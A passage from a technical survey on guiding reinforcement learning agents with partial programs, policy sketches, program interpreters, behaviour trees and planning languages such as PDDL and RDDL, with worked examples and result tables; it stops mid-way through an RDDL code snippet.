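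Concurrency also interferes with the three-part split, because different peasants are in different subroutines and the group has no single "rest of the subroutine". Keeping separate values for each thread makes the split usable again. Russell compares four learners in a test with 15 peasants: one without a program, one with a program and a single undivided value, one with values divided by thread, and one with values divided by both thread and subroutine. He concludes that dividing the reward among threads restores the credit assignment that concurrency disrupts. Marthi and colleagues report that their algorithms can remain efficient even when the number of joint choices is exponential.

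Twelve years later, Bai, Russell and Chen applied the approach to a simulated robot soccer task in which one team tries to keep the ball (*Concurrent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Keepaway*, 2017). They wrote a single abstract machine from one keeper's point of view and ran a copy for each player.

### DTGolog: planning the open choices

A planner with a model of the environment can fill in a partial program without trial runs. Golog is a robot programming language built on the situation calculus, a logical notation for actions and their effects. Its programs contain loops and conditionals along with open choices. The developer sketches a strategy, and the system searches for a way to execute it successfully (*Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots*, 2024).

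*Decision-Theoretic, High-level Agent Programming in the Situation Calculus* (Boutilier, Reiter and colleagues, 2000) introduces DTGolog, which adds probabilities and rewards to Golog. The user writes axioms that state when each action is possible and how it changes the world. For an action with an uncertain result, the user lists the possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, a robot that sets off for an office might arrive with probability 0.9 and otherwise end up in the hallway.

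The interpreter works through the program and returns a policy, its expected value, and the probability that the program runs to completion:

- For an action with a certain result, it adds the current reward to the value of the rest of the program.
- For an action with several outcomes, it evaluates the rest of the program after each one and weights the values by their probabilities. The policy then includes a sensing step to find out which outcome occurred.
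- For a test, it continues if the condition holds and stops otherwise.
- For an open choice, it evaluates every option and keeps the best.

DTGolog never selects an option that is certain to fail when another has some chance of success. Otherwise, it compares only expected values, so it can prefer an option that rarely completes the program to one that nearly always completes it but has a slightly lower expected value.

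Boutilier and colleagues tested the language on a mobile robot that delivers mail in an office building. The program serves one person at a time by picking up the mail, going to the person's office, handing it over and returning. The only open choice is whom to serve next. Rewards fall with time, and people may be out.

In this example, each attempt takes 10 minutes. Ray's delivery is worth 30 minus the time in minutes, and Craig's is worth 20 minus half the time. Craig is always in.

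| Probability that Ray is in | Expected value, Ray first | Expected value, Craig first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 20 + 10 = 26 | 15 + 0.8 × 10 = 23 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 20 + 10 = 14 | 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 17 |

The best order changes with the probability that the high-priority recipient is in his office, without any change to the program. Boutilier and colleagues saw the order switch in their tests when they lowered this probability.

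The program also made the search feasible. Without it, the interpreter could look only seven actions ahead in about a minute, which is barely enough to serve one person. With it, the results were:

| Recipients | Planning time | Probability of completing the program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 1 second | 0.94 |
| 4 | about 9 seconds | 0.93 |
| 5 | about 6 minutes | 0.88 |

The five-person problem requires looking about 30 actions ahead in an MDP with more than 2.7 billion states. Adding one recipient increased the time from 9 seconds to 6 minutes, which suggests that even this program would not have scaled much further with the same search method.

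The delivery program can also rule out the best policy. Suppose two offices are 5 minutes from the mail room and 1 minute from each other, and each delivery is worth 30 minus its arrival time in minutes. If the robot serves one person at a time, it arrives after 5 and 15 minutes and earns 25 + 15 = 40. If it carried both items at once, it would arrive after 5 and 6 minutes and earn 25 + 24 = 49. Boutilier and colleagues point out that their program excludes such combined trips. This doesn't reduce the reward if the robot can carry only one item. Otherwise, the programmer can accept lower reward in return for faster planning, or add a choice to take a second item.

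Unlike HAMQ-learning, DTGolog must be given every outcome and its probability in advance. It can then find a policy before the robot moves, and a new one as soon as a number in the model changes. But if the model overestimates how often Ray is in, the planner computes a schedule that is best for the model and may not be best for the real office. HAMQ-learning would correct such an error through experience, but it needed 270,000 steps in a maze, far more than a mail robot could make in reasonable time without a simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Golog Programs with First-Order State-Abstraction* (Beck and Lakemeyer, 2012) combines the two approaches by using learning to resolve a Golog program's open choices.

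Other successors kept the planner. Ferrein, Fritz and Lakemeyer, in *On-line Decision-Theoretic Golog for Unpredictable Domains*, note that decision-theoretic planning generally can't handle programs with sensing actions, which a robot needs because it has to measure its own position constantly. They build on an on-line version by Soutchanski, in which the robot plans only parts of the program while it runs. Ferrein and Lakemeyer, in *Logic-based Robot Control in Highly Dynamic Domains*, describe Readylog, a Golog dialect they used to control soccer and service robots.

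### Deep networks and programs written by models

These partial programs saw little use once neural networks became standard in reinforcement learning. No experiment has established why, but several properties of the languages make them awkward to combine with networks. The convergence results for HAMQ-learning cover tables of values in finite environments. A network would also need the program's state as an input, and that state can include a stack of unfinished calls and data of any size. Russell gives the example of an ALisp program that chooses which branch of a search tree to examine next, so its state contains the whole tree, and it may run for a very long time before any reward arrives.

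Like task specifications, partial programs need a reliable test for every fact they mention, such as "the hallway has ended". These tests are hard to build from camera images alone. Policy sketches are easier to combine with neural networks because they contain little more than a list of subtask names.

Russell also asks where ALisp programs come from, and notes that many researchers have sought methods that start from nothing. *Automatic formation of the structure of abstract machines in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2018) tries to build the machines automatically by grouping similar states. If this works, it saves the programmer effort, but the machines no longer contain the human knowledge that accounted for the speedup in the maze.

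Language models can also supply programs. *InnateCoder* (2025) is based on the hypothesis that a foundation model is unlikely to write a strong complete policy, but that its programs contain useful pieces. The system breaks these programs into shorter ones that serve as options, which are actions that last several steps. The tests include MicroRTS, a small strategy game, and Karel, a simple robot programming environment. The paper acknowledges that the model may have seen programs for both during training.

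*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) cites hierarchies of machines as a formal account of partial control programs, but in its own system a language model proposes edits during development and automated tests evaluate them. This produces a compiler that turns a goal written in a supplied goal language into a program that runs without the model. The tests use combinations of goals and constraints longer than any in training. Parr and Russell's agent can still adjust its open choices by trial and error after the programmer has finished, whereas this compiler is frozen before deployment.

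## Policy sketches and agents that carry out a given program

A policy sketch contains much less than a partial program. It is a short list of subtask names, with no explanation of what the names mean. Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, illustrate the idea with a crafting game that includes these two tasks:

- make plank: get wood, use toolshed
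- make stick: get wood, use workbench

The agent receives the lists and a reward for each finished plank or stick. Neither indicates that "get wood" refers to wood. But the lists show that both tasks start with the same subtask, so what the agent learns about the start of one task also applies to the other.

### One policy for each name

The learner creates a small neural network, called a subpolicy, for each name and uses it in every task whose sketch contains that name. At each step, the subpolicy chooses a basic action or a STOP action, which passes control to the next subpolicy in the sketch.

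The subpolicy has to learn from the task reward when to stop. Sharing it between tasks makes this easier. If the "get wood" subpolicy always took the agent on to the toolshed after it picked up wood, the agent would still make planks, but it would often end up in the wrong place for making sticks. Training on both tasks therefore favours stopping once the agent has the wood.

After a run of task k, the learner adjusts the parameters $\theta_b$ of each subpolicy b that took part. For an action a in state s, the adjustment is proportional to

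$$\nabla_{\theta_b} \log \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\big(q - c_k(s)\big),$$

where q is the discounted reward that followed and $c_k(s)$ is the reward that a second learned function, the critic, expects from that state in task k. Actions that led to more reward than expected become more likely.

Each task has its own critic because the same state can have different values in different tasks. Suppose runs from a certain state usually earn 0.6 in the plank task and 0.2 in the stick task, where the workbench is far away. A stick run that earns 0.3 is better than usual. Training with a shared critic that predicts the average, 0.4, would make the actions in that run less likely, while training with the stick task's own critic makes them more likely. In the crafting game, replacing the critics with a constant cut performance after three million episodes by more than half.

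Training begins with the shortest sketches, because an untrained agent almost never completes four or five subtasks by chance. When the average reward on every current task reaches 0.8 out of 1, the learner adds sketches one subtask longer. It also samples tasks in proportion to 1 minus their average reward, so a task at 0.5 gets five times as many runs as one at 0.9.

### Trained tasks, new sketches and no sketch

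Andreas and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In the crafting game, the agent gathers materials and combines them at workstations. In the maze of rooms, some with locked doors, the sketches list directions such as "left" and "up". In the cliff environment, the agent controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot to walk it along a winding path. The cliff task gives small rewards for progress, so only the first two environments test learning from a reward at the end.

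The method earned more reward than the baselines in all three environments. In the crafting game, the agent was also tested on two tasks it had not trained on, "make bed" and "make axe". In one test, it received the sketches for these tasks and had to carry them out without further training. In the other, it received no sketch and learned by trial and error which subpolicies to run and in what order.

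| Method | Training tasks | New tasks with a sketch | New tasks without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subpolicy per name | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One network that reads the whole sketch | 49% | 1% | not applicable |
| A separate network for each task | 44% | not applicable | 1% |
| Option-critic, which learns its own skills without sketches | 47% | not applicable | 42% |

Access to the sketches isn't enough, because the network in the second row received the same sketches and training schedule but could not carry out new sketches.

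The 77% result for new sketches is weaker evidence than it appears, because it covers two tasks and only "make bed" required a new combination. The sketch for the other task, "make axe", is get wood, use workbench, get iron, use toolshed. The training task "get gem" begins with the same four names and then adds "use axe", so the agent had already practised the whole "make axe" sequence.

Another baseline also did worse in the training comparison. It was essentially a hierarchy of abstract machines with a deep network, and it learned one value function for all tasks and subtasks. Andreas and colleagues argue that such hierarchies need strong assumptions about rewards and states. They avoid these assumptions by separating the subpolicies from the critics.

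### Why a sketch cannot serve as a reward

The names in a sketch are arbitrary labels, so replacing "get wood" with "blue" in every sketch would not change training. A reward for getting wood would require a test of whether the agent has wood, which the name doesn't provide.

A subpolicy signals the end of its subtask only by choosing the STOP action. If the learner rewarded each STOP, the subpolicies would learn to stop immediately, and the agent would reach the end of the plank sketch without collecting any wood. The environment therefore has to recognise a finished plank and give the reward. In SPECTRL, by contrast, *achieve wood* refers to a predicate, which the compiler can turn into a reward. A reward sketch has a different gap, because it specifies the events but omits the reward amounts.

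Sketches are easy to write because they have no completion tests, but this means that what a subpolicy learns depends on the tasks that use it. "Use axe" appears in only one crafting sketch, so its subpolicy can learn any behaviour that finishes that task, even if the behaviour doesn't match the name.

Recent systems use language models to write the list and add the missing information about progress. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to divide a robot task into subtasks such as "Grasp object", and combines these with a function that measures progress. In *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026), a language model proposes several lists of subgoals, such as "pick up the key", "open the door", "reach the goal". The system trains an agent with each list and keeps the one with the highest average return. A vision-language model, which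 processes both images and text, then compares the current image with each subgoal and selects the best match as the active one. The agent no longer has to learn when a subtask ends, but its training depends on how well the vision-language model matches images to subgoals.

### Programs with conditions and loops

A sketch always lists the same steps, whatever the agent finds. Sun, Wu and Lim (2020), in *Program Guided Agent*, replace the list with a program that can react to the environment. Their language has three kinds of element:

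- **subtasks**, such as mine(Gold), goto(4, 2), sell(Gold) and build_bridge();
- **questions about the world**, such as whether there is a river or how much gold the agent holds;
- **control flow**, which consists of if, else, while and loops with a fixed number of repetitions.

An interpreter with fixed rules works through the program's lines in order. It passes each condition it reaches to a perception module, a neural network that predicts whether the condition holds in the current state. It passes each subtask to a policy network, which chooses the basic actions.

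Sun and colleagues train the perception module separately, using randomly sampled states and the correct answers. They train the policy by reinforcement learning, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it completes the whole program. One network handles every subtask. Its input includes ten numbers that encode the subtask's type, material and target square. Using these numbers to scale and shift the network's internal features worked better than adding them to the input.

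In the following example, the map has two pieces of gold, and the agent starts with wood but no gold:

```
while env[Gold] > 0:
    mine(Gold)
    if agent[Gold] > 1:
        sell(Gold)
place(Wood, 2, 3)
```

| Step | Question | Correct answer | Next subtask | Gold on the map afterwards | Gold held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there gold on the map? | yes | mine(Gold) | 1 | 1 |
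| 2 | Does the agent hold more than one piece? | no | none | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Is there gold on the map? | yes | mine(Gold) | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | Does the agent hold more than one piece? | yes | sell(Gold) | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Is there gold on the map? | no | place(Wood, 2, 3) | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the perception module wrongly outputs "no" at step 4. The interpreter skips the sale, finds no more gold on the map and directs the agent to place the wood. The agent completes every subtask it receives but fails the program, because it ends with two pieces of gold and has sold none. The interpreter doesn't go back to the sale because it never repeats the check.

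Errors in the loop condition can do more damage. A wrong "no" at step 3 ends the loop with gold still on the map, while a wrong "yes" at step 5 sends the agent to mine gold that doesn't exist, a subtask it can never finish.

### Programs compared with English instructions

Sun and colleagues generated 4,000 training programs and two test sets of 500 programs each. Programs in the harder set were about twice as long, averaging 9.8 lines. Annotators translated all the programs into English. The baseline networks took a whole instruction as input, in English or as a program, and learned to choose the moves directly.

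| Instruction | Learner | Standard test programs | Longer programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | LSTM, a network that reads word by word | 54.9% | 32.4% |
| English | transformer | 52.5% | 38.2% |
| Program | LSTM | 56.7% | 38.8% |
| Program | transformer | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| Program | network that follows the program's tree structure | 50.1% | 42.2% |
| Program | interpreter, perception module and policy | 94.0% | 91.8% |

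The baselines received the correct answer to every possible question at every step, even during testing. They therefore struggled with following the instruction, which the interpreter does by applying rules.

The format alone made little difference on the standard set. The LSTM did about two points better with programs than with English, and the transformer did three points worse. Programs helped both networks more on the longer set, but the biggest gain by far came from adding the interpreter and its modules. The experiment therefore supports executing instructions by rule more strongly than writing them as programs. Sun and colleagues suggest translating English into programs as future work, which would let users write in English and still benefit from the interpreter.

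Such a translator would have to deal with ambiguity. One annotator told the agent to place an iron on a square "and repeat 4 times", then continued straight into a condition for selling gold. The original program places iron five times and then checks once whether to sell. The sentence could also mean placing iron once and then making the check four times. In a program, the position of the loop determines which steps are repeated.

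### When the answers come from a camera

Wrong answers compound over a program, as subtask failures do. If each of the five answers in the gold example is independently correct 90% of the time, all five are correct in 59% of runs.

Perception was relatively easy for Sun and colleagues because their world is a small grid. Success hardly changed when the networks received rendered images of the grid instead of symbolic maps (93.2% on the standard set and 91.4% on the longer programs). In failed runs, the first subtask to fail was most often one that involved going to a square or placing something there, especially near the edge of the map. Their analysis of these runs doesn't measure how often a wrong answer had sent the agent to the wrong subtask.

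Physical robots make perception much harder. *PLanAR* (2026) evaluates eight systems on a sorting task. Each system uses a single vision-language model to interpret the task, find objects and check the results. Most failures came from locating objects and checking results. Some models reported that the gripper was empty after a successful pick. With six checks per trial, the paper estimates that a model with 90% accuracy on still images would complete only about 53% of trials.

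Some of a program's tests can be unreliable even when their average accuracy is high. In the experiment with a Franka robot arm in *SkillWrapper* (2025), a vision-language model was always right on four of six predicates but only 60% accurate on the other two. Its average accuracy was 87%, but a program that branches on one of the two weak predicates would take the wrong branch 40% of the time. The paper notes that even one flipped truth value can make a symbolic plan fail.

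Better reasoning would fix only some of these errors. *Guardian* (2025) examines cases in which a vision-language model misjudged whether a robot had succeeded. In 68% to 93% of the errors, depending on the dataset, the model's first mistake was describing the image inaccurately. In the rest, it described the image correctly but drew the wrong conclusion.

### Programs as tasks and programs as policies

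The gold program is a task that the agent has to carry out. It resembles the partial programs in ALisp, except that Sun and colleagues' agent earns its reward for completing the program, whereas an ALisp agent follows its program to earn rewards defined separately.

A programmatic policy is a program that chooses the agent's actions itself, in place of a neural network. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, present a one-line policy for cart-pole:

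*if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0, push left; otherwise push right.*

Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. If the cart is centred, nothing is moving and the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right, the formula gives −0.82, so the policy pushes the cart right, back under the pole. This policy scored 500, the maximum. A reader can predict every action from the formula, but the goal of keeping the pole upright is in the reward function, not the formula.

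Learning such a program is difficult because its structure can't change gradually. An earlier method trains a weighted mixture of many programs and then keeps the most likely one, which discards whatever the others contributed. On *Door Key*, the mixture earned an average reward of 0.63 and the extracted program 0.32. Further training raised the program's reward to 0.66, but the three runs differed widely. DiPRL penalises the spread of the mixture during training, so one program has almost all the weight by the end. DiPRL earned 0.95, close to the 0.97 of a neural network policy. However, its language has "if" and "else" but no loops, and Hu and colleagues have not yet tested whether people find the resulting programs easier to understand.

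The compiler in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* turns a task program for a survival game into a rule program that controls the agent. A task has up to eight stages, each requiring the agent to reach a floor or hold certain materials. A stage can also require the agent to keep a reserve until the end. One example task requires the agent to reach floor 1, return to floor 0, acquire six coal and keep at least two of them, then reach floor 2. A separate monitor checks progress against the simulator's state, so the agent can't pass a stage by wrongly declaring it complete.

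Development used only tasks of two to four stages. The test used 48 new tasks, each in 32 new worlds, and averaged the results of five independently developed compilers. The control was the original controller, which ignores the requested stages, plus a filter that stops it from consuming reserved materials.

| Stages in the task | Compiled programs | Original controller with filter |
|---|---|---|
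| 2–4 | 74.9% | 57.0% |
| 5–6 | 71.8% | 34.2% |
| 7–8 | 67.2% | 17.4% |
| All 48 tasks | 71.3% | 36.2% |

The control often completes short tasks by accident, because it explores floors and gathers materials anyway. The longest tasks therefore show more clearly what the compiler adds.

Following the stages in order helped very little. A hand-written controller that travelled to each required floor and gathered each required material completed 36.9% of the tasks. One difficulty is that reserves can block crafting. For example, an agent that must keep two coal and has exactly two can't make anything that uses coal. The compiled programs gather extra materials and adjust their routes to avoid such problems, though tasks with several materials remained the hardest, at 61.1% completion.

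On a subset of 12 tasks, the ready-made compilers (69.5%) did about as well as running a new language-model search for each task (65.6%). The task language has no conditions or loops, and the agent observes the game as symbols, so these results don't show how well the approach would work on branching tasks or with camera images.

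## Behaviour trees with learned parts

A behaviour tree is a program that chooses which of an agent's actions to run at every time step. Game developers created these trees to control computer characters, and roboticists later adopted them, as Pereira and Engel (2015) recount in *A Framework for Constrained and Adaptive Behavior-Based Agents*. In Sun and colleagues' programs, the interpreter repeats a check only inside a loop. A behaviour tree normally restarts from the top at every step, so it can react when something the agent achieved earlier is undone.

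### Ticks and return values

At each step, the root of the tree sends a signal, the tick, down through the branches. Every node that the tick reaches returns success, failure or running to its parent. Four types of node are enough for the key-and-door task:

| Node | Effect of a tick |
|---|---|
| condition | tests the current state and returns success or failure, never running |
| action | acts on the environment and returns running until it succeeds or fails |
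| sequence | ticks its children in order, stops at the first failure or running and returns it; returns success if all succeed |
| fallback | ticks its children in order, stops at the first success or running and returns it; returns failure if all fail |

A tree for the task, leaving out the hazard, could be:

```
fallback
    condition: at the goal
    sequence
        fallback
            condition: door open
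            sequence
                fallback
                    condition: has key
                    action: fetch key
                action: open door
        action: go to goal
```

This tree follows backward chaining, a design method that Kartašev, Salér and Ögren (2021) use in *Improving the Performance of Backward Chained Behavior Trees that use Reinforcement Learning*. The designer replaces the goal condition with a fallback that checks the condition and, if it does not hold, runs an action to achieve it. The designer then expands any preconditions of that action in the same way.

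Here are three ticks from one run, in which "fetch key" and "open door" include the walk to the key or door:

| Tick | Situation | At the goal | Door open | Has key | Action that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start of the run | failure | failure | failure | fetch key |
| 2 | agent carries the key towards the door | failure | failure | success | open door |
| 3 | agent has dropped the key | failure | failure | failure | fetch key |

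On each tick, the action returns "running" and every node above it passes this status up, so the tree never reaches "go to goal". No line of the program handles a dropped key, but the agent goes back for it because the tree repeats the test. Once the door is open, the tree stops checking for the key. If the door is open from the start, the agent never fetches the key, whereas the partial program for the same task would fetch it anyway.

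Pereira and Engel also describe a sequence with memory, which resumes at the child that was running and skips the earlier ones. If the innermost sequence had memory, the third tick would go straight to "open door", and the agent would stand at a locked door without a key.

### What the tree leaves out

The tree fixes an order of priority and tests conditions, but it does not measure quality. The root returns success whether the agent reaches the goal in 20 steps or 300. The tree also does not rank different routes to the key.

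Ordinary conditions also test only the current state. A designer can put "not on the hazard" at the front of a sequence, so that the tree stops or switches to an escape action when the test fails. But if the agent crosses the hazard and survives, the test succeeds again, and the tree can still return success at the goal. SPECTRL's "ensuring" would reject the same run. A learner that should prefer short or safe runs therefore needs a reward in addition to the tree. Designers have added learning in three places.

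### A learned policy inside an action node

Pereira and Engel's *learning action node* contains its own reinforcement learning problem. The designer chooses what the node observes, which actions it can take and what earns a reward. For a node that grasps objects, the observation could be the object's position relative to the hand, and a successful grasp could earn a positive reward. The node learns only while it receives ticks, so a branch with higher priority can interrupt it at any step.

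The idea was tested in a simulation of a firefighter moving through rooms. Each room has a victim with probability 0.5 and a fire with probability 0.5. The tree makes the agent save the victim first, then put out the fire, then leave. There are three types of fire and three extinguishers, each of which works on one type. The learner observes only the type of fire and receives +10 for the right extinguisher and −10 for a wrong one.

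In 30 trials of 400 iterations each, the agent always chose the right one of the three behaviours, because the tree fixes when each behaviour runs. The learner had nine values to estimate, and no action could be interrupted because each finished in one step.

### A learned choice among a node's children

The designer may know the agent's behaviours but not when each should run. Pereira and Engel's example is a simulated animal that can find food, eat, rest, hide or run from predators. Their *learning composite node* replaces the fixed order of a sequence or fallback with a learned choice. The learner observes whatever state the designer specifies, and its actions are the node's children. The reward can come from the task or from the child's return value, with success giving a positive reward and failure a negative one. The chosen child runs until it succeeds or fails, unless a higher-priority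 branch interrupts it.

In a second firefighting test, this node chose among the three behaviours after observing whether the room had a victim and a fire. It chose correctly 97.4% of the time for saving victims and 99.1% for the other two behaviours. The errors come from trial and error during training. The test shows that the node can learn a priority, but it gives no reason to prefer learning here, since the designer already knew the right order.

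*QL-BT* (Child and Dey, 2013) starts from an existing tree. As Kartašev and colleagues describe it, the method treats the tree's lowest-level sequences as the learner's actions and estimates their value in each state. It then gives each sequence a condition that succeeds only when that sequence has the highest value. The tree evaluates these conditions at every tick, so the choice can change while an action is still running. This makes the agent responsive, but it could switch back and forth between two sequences with nearly equal values.

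### Rewards from the status of nodes

A tree can also supply rewards without controlling the agent. In *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026), one policy chooses every action and the tree tracks its progress. Each subtask has one test for whether it is complete and another for whether the agent is near the relevant object. The agent gets a reward when a test that the tick reaches becomes true, and a penalty when it becomes false.

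If the penalty for losing the key is at least as large as the reward for picking it up, as in Zhou and Li's reward sketch, the agent cannot gain by repeatedly picking it up and losing it. Unlike a one-time bonus, these rewards also give the agent a reason to retrieve a key it has lost.

The tree never interrupts the policy, but it can restrict the policy's actions. Near a door, for example, the agent may only turn or toggle the door. This also prevents the agent from dropping the key on purpose.

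The experiments compare four kinds of feedback. One test trained policies on a grid in which the agent takes a key from a box and unlocks a door, then transferred them to a quadcopter simulator for 100 episodes. In the random version, the agent could accidentally lose the key with probability 0.05.

| Feedback during training | Success, no accidents | Success, random drops |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the finished task only | 0% | 0% |
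| One-time reward for each subtask | 5% | 57% |
| Rewards and penalties from the tree | 94% | 45% |
| The same, with restricted actions | 97% | 94% |

The one-time rewards beat the tree's rewards when the key could drop at random, even though the penalties seem designed for that case. Only the version with restricted actions did well in both columns. The evidence for the tree's rewards themselves is stronger in a task where a simulated arm moves a block to one of two targets. The arm almost never succeeded with one-time rewards, but it succeeded more than 60% of the time with the tree's rewards, with or without restricted actions.

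These rewards depend on accurate tests. In one task, a language model wrote "the door is open" as the test for completing a subtask. The door disappears from the grid's record while the agent stands in the doorway, so the test would have become false as the agent walked through. A logic solver found the problem, and the model corrected the test.

The policy in these experiments observes the environment and the task but not the tree. Identical observations can therefore lead to different rewards, depending on what was true at the previous check. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) also gives the policy the active part of the tree as an input. In a simulated computer network, this improved the average final result by 14.5% against one of two opponents and made little difference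 against the other.

### Actions that undo each other

A policy inside an action node can achieve its own subgoal and still interfere with the rest of the tree. Kartašev and colleagues studied this in the video game *Minecraft*. Their agent has to be safe from fire and hostile creatures, and not hungry. It can get food by killing a cow, which requires a sword.

While the agent chases a cow, three conditions from elsewhere in the tree have to stay true: the agent is safe from fire, it is safe from hostile creatures, and it still has the sword. If one fails, the tree interrupts the chase to restore that condition. Suppose a fire burns between the agent and the cow. If the chase policy has learned only to approach the cow, the agent runs towards the fire, the tree switches to "escape from fire", the agent backs away, and the chase resumes in the same direction. This loop can repeat forever even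 though each action does its own job perfectly.

The fix adds these conditions to the training of each action. The agent receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching the subgoal and loses 0.1 at each step. If it breaks a condition, it receives a penalty, the training episode ends, or both. Kartašev and colleagues trained two actions, "defeat hostile" and "chase cow", for 2 million steps each, and ran the whole tree for 1,000 episodes in each of two scenarios.

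| Training of the two actions | Start near a hostile: episodes with a violation | Average steps to finish | Start hungry: episodes with a violation | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoal reward only | 20.8% | 446 | 100% | 952 |
| Penalty of 10 per step | 5.6% | 422 | 18.6% | 303 |
| Episode ends | 3.4% | 437 | 1.1% | 184 |
| Episode ends with a penalty of 1,000 | 2.9% | 460 | 0% | 176 |

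In the first scenario, the violations had little effect, because the agent could step out of the fire at once. In the second, they made the task take more than five times as long. Kartašev and colleagues attribute the delay to fights with a hostile creature that the agent had disturbed, although their results table labels these violations as fire. The benefit of protecting a condition thus depends on how much work restoring it takes.

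Interruptions also determine the states from which each policy learns. When a violated condition ends an episode, Kartašev and colleagues let the rest of the tree restore the condition instead of resetting the game. The next episode starts in whatever state the agent is then in, as it would in normal use.

An action's success can also depend on the actions that ran before it, as in other tasks with successive subtasks. *Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees* (Kartašev and Ögren, 2023) combines a learned "move to box" action with a hand-written "push" action. As "move to box" learned to arrive faster, "push" failed more often, and only 39.6% of runs succeeded. Success rose to 96.7% when the reward for arriving reflected how well "push" could continue from there.

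### When a guarantee applies

Penalties discourage violations but still allow them. *Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (Rietz, Kartašev and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the actions that would lead to a violation. It relies on an existing theorem about when a tree is certain to succeed.

Number the actions in their intended order. Let $\Omega_i$ be the set of states in which the tree runs action i, and $S_0$ the set in which the whole tree succeeds. The states that keep the progress made so far are

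$$C_i = \Omega_i \cup \Omega_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup \Omega_n \cup S_0 .$$

The theorem requires that action i never take the agent out of $C_i$, and that it take the agent out of $\Omega_i$ within a fixed number of steps h. The agent can then only move forward. With four actions and h = 50, the tree succeeds within 200 steps.

A neural network can break either condition. To enforce the first, Rietz and colleagues train a second network to estimate whether the agent can still avoid a violation. Let $l(x)$ be 1 if state x lies in $C_i$ and −1 otherwise, and let $f(x,u)$ be the state that follows action u. The estimate approximates

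$$V(x) = \min\{\,l(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\,\}.$$

The minimum makes a state bad if every way forward from it eventually leads to a violation. In one test, a slope next to an unsafe area is allowed, but an agent that steps onto it slides into the unsafe area whatever it does. The slope therefore gets the value −1, and the method blocks the step onto it. Without constraints, the agent entered the unsafe area on its way to the goal, retreated under a separate safety action, and repeated this endlessly.

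A larger test used a simulated warehouse robot that carries items while avoiding a forklift. Its tree combines learned policies for moving, grasping and placing. The results cover 1,000 episodes per method:

| Training | Success | Ran out of time | Episodes that broke "have item" | Episodes that broke "safe from forklift" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 78% | 3% | 54.6% | 37.7% |
| No constraints, added afterwards | 44% | 31% | 0.2% | 34.4% |
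| Penalties | 83% | 1% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
| Penalties, constraints added afterwards | 82% | 1% | 1.1% | 27.3% |
| Constraints during training | 93% | 0% | 0% | 19.3% |

The second row shows why the theorem needs both conditions. Adding constraints after training nearly eliminated lost items, but it blocked actions the policies had learned to rely on. Rietz and colleagues give the example of a "place" policy that learned to drop the item from too high. With that action blocked, the robot has no other way to finish and stalls until time runs out.

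Even the best version broke the forklift condition in about a fifth of episodes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. The constraints are learned estimates, and Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary exploration may not collect enough data to make them reliable. The first policy also needed 5 million recorded steps from an unconstrained robot before its own training, which took 100 million steps.

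In *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, Sprague and Ögren (2018) add a learned component to a tree that is already guaranteed to be safe and to reach its goal. Their method preserves both guarantees even if the component is unreliable, and they illustrate it on an inverted pendulum.

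## Planning languages as definitions of learning tasks

A designer who builds a behaviour tree by backward chaining has to know what each action requires and achieves. A description in a planning language records this information along with a starting state and a goal, and a program called a planner works out which actions lead from one to the other. Researchers have used such descriptions to generate training environments, divide tasks into subtasks and shape rewards.

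### Actions with preconditions and effects

The standard language for tasks with certain outcomes is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Silver and Chitnis (2020), in *PDDLGym*, describe its two kinds of file. A domain file contains the predicates and the actions, each with preconditions and effects. A problem file lists the objects, the facts that are true at the start, and the goal. The actions for the key-and-door task could be:

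```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?k - key ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (agent-in ?r) (key-in ?k ?r))
  :effect (and (holding ?k) (not (key-in ?k ?r))))

(:action open-door
  :parameters (?d - door ?k - key ?r - room)
  :precondition (and (agent-in ?r) (door-of ?d ?r) (holding ?k))
  :effect (open ?d))

(:action go-through
  :parameters (?d - door ?from ?to - room)
  :precondition (and (agent-in ?from) (door-of ?d ?from)
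                     (door-of ?d ?to) (open ?d))
  :effect (and (agent-in ?to) (not (agent-in ?from))))
```

The problem file fills in one particular building:

```
(:objects key1 - key  door1 - door  room-a room-b - room)
(:init (agent-in room-a) (key-in key1 room-a)
       (door-of door1 room-a) (door-of door1 room-b))
(:goal (agent-in room-b))
```

Names with a question mark are placeholders for objects, so the same domain file works for a building with fifty rooms. Any fact missing from the initial list counts as false, so the door starts closed. When an action's preconditions hold, the planner deletes the facts marked "not" and adds the others. The shortest plan is to pick up the key, open the door, and go through.

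These files leave out the squares, the hazard and the agent's individual moves. The goal describes only the final state, so it can't require an earlier visit to a room unless a fact records that visit.

### Probabilities and simultaneous actions

The International Planning Competition added tasks with uncertain outcomes in 2004. Younes, Littman and colleagues created the language PPDDL for these tasks, which attaches probabilities to the effects of PDDL actions (*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, 2005).

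The Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language (RDDL, pronounced "riddle") is organised around state variables instead of actions. For each variable, the user writes a formula that gives the probabilities of its next value. If picking up a key works 90% of the time, the formula for "holding" could be, in simplified notation:

```
holding'(?k) = if holding(?k) then true
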